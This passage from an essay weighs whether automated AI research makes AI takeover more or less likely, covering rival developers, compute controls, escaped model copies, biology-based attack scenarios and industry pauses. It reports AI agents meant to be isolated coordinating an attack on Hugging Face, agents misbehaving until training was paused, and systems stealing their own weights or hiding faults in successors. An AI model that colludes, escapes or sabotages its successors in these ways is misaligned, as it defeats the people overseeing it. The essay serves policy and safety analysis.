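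Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that the extra time is worth having unless the catch-up afterwards does more harm than the delay did good, and that companies may lift the limits gradually or not at all. They would also restrict research into better pretraining methods, which would prevent some of the build-up but would be much harder to check than a score. Their argument is persuasive if people use the time to fix monitoring. Otherwise, people will face the same problem later with less warning. Somebody would also have to decide whether a company had reached its milestone, and Pachocki did not say who.

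### Several developers instead of one

A misaligned system needs a large advantage over everyone else to seize control, even if nobody has noticed it. In the classic story, it had that advantage because no other system was nearly as capable. Today several companies have models of similar strength and use similar methods, so it would be hard for one company to pull far ahead without the others following.

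In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that the next explosion will come from many agents and people working together, more like a growing city than the single enormous mind of the classic story. They want institutions with checks and balances to govern it. This is the most hopeful version of the changed-conclusions view, because a city has police, courts and competing interests that could restrain one bad actor.

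It is a reasonable description of how AI companies work now, but it is less convincing as a reason for safety, because a hundred thousand copies of one model that share a bad goal are more like one actor than like the residents of a city. Separate agents can also work together against the people in charge of them without merging into one mind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

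Rival companies give better protection than rival copies of the same model, since their models have different weights and their staff have strong reasons to expose a competitor's failure. But rivalry also makes companies hurry. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the company that built Sable might have stopped the run if its monitoring had been better, but meanwhile another company with fewer precautions "would charge ahead". Anthropic likewise worries that some companies would quietly ignore a pause. Each company might want everyone to slow down, yet keep going if it expects the others to keep going.

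Having several developers therefore makes it less likely that one system gets too far ahead for anyone to stop, but more likely that somebody builds a misaligned one. Rivals can check one another only while a lead of a few months gives little advantage, so which effect is larger depends on how fast automated research improves AI.

### Compute as a way to stop it

Yudkowsky's seed AI could spread to computers across the internet, but automated research runs on a company's compute, in buildings that people can find and shut down. A misaligned system that depends on those buildings is easier to stop than one that can run anywhere, so in this respect automated research clearly lowers the risk of takeover.

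Escape would not necessarily remove that dependence. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's hardware could stand in for about 20 million researchers. If so, an escaped copy with a thousandth as much hardware could stand in for about 20,000. The company would have a thousand times as much labour and could use it to hunt for the copy, assuming the copies it still ran were on its side. But 20,000 tireless researchers is more than a leading AI company employs, so an escaped system could do a lot of harm without ever catching up with the company.

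Regulators have also relied on compute, using the size of a training run to decide which developers to watch. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on advanced AI were mostly based on the assumption that companies would progress by making pretraining larger, when they were turning to reasoning methods instead. Many people thought at the time that pretraining had stalled. It has since started to improve again, but his point has become more relevant because companies now improve models in several ways, only some of which need a larger training run.

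A software intelligence explosion would weaken this method of control further. It needs no new chips, so a government that tracked chip sales and data centre construction might see nothing unusual while AI became far more capable. Better software also reduces the hardware a dangerous system needs. If a system needs 10,000 chips today and software becomes a hundred times as efficient, it will need only 100, which far more people could obtain.

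People who think experiments need compute in nearly fixed proportion to labour don't expect this to happen quickly, so they still see limits on compute as a strong control. Those who disagree would have to control what happens inside data centres instead of how many there are. The September paper therefore proposes a power to pause particular jobs, which would work even on existing chips. Using it would require inspectors who can tell an automated research run from ordinary work, and no government currently has many of them.

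### How much a takeover depends on the response

In her exchange with Harms, Clara Collier doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over. She called taking over the world a "two-place function" because it depends on the world as well as the AI, so no particular level of intelligence guarantees success. She thought there was a huge range of ability in which AI would beat human experts but still be unable to overpower humanity on its own. The outcome in that range depends on how people respond, including people with their own AI systems.

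Her main example was biology. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, and in many others, the AI designs something deadly and has laboratories make it. Biologists she had spoken to were very sceptical that this could work without many rounds of real experiments, which take a long time to set up. She thought persuasion and prediction might be hard for similar reasons. People make the same objection to the growth claim, that some things can't be learned by thinking in a data centre. The objection is stronger here because a company can run experiments on its own models all day, while a system planning a takeover has to experiment in the outside world, where people might notice.

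In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, take a related position. They think AI will transform society and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They expect the effects to arrive as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Overpowering humanity would be an extremely open-ended task, so on their view automated AI research might produce superhuman programmers long before it produced anything that could do that. They recommend reforming institutions and think the most neglected defence is making society more resilient.

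Slow organisations delay defence as well as progress. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each person. A hostile AI system would look for this kind of imbalance. In computer security, where attack and defence can both run at the speed of software, defenders have a better chance of keeping up if they install the fixes.

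Narrow abilities can also be enough to cause a disaster. A system that excelled only at breaking into computers could steal its own weights, shut down infrastructure or hide faults in its successors. None of this would give it control of the world, and it might leave people alive, forewarned and much more careful. Collier's argument is therefore good against the claim that takeover is certain, but does less to show that takeover is unlikely. On that argument, the outcome depends on how well people respond. Automated research gives them less time to do so, which raises the risk unless they have AI help they can trust.

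Recent events give some evidence of how companies react to warnings. Fortune (2026) reported in September that leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, including Kaplan and Pachocki, had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Each paused some training after its own agents had misbehaved, and some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. A commentator whom many believe to work at OpenAI called this a possible success story, but suggested that next time the companies should pause before they lose control of anything.

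That is a better response than the companies gave in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, and it counts against the idea that nobody would react at all. But the real companies stopped after the fact, for a short time, and nobody outside could have made them. Companies will also lose more progress by pausing as research speeds up. If progress reaches four times its present rate, a company would lose as much in a two-week pause as it would in eight weeks now, and its managers would know that a rival could use those two weeks to pass them.
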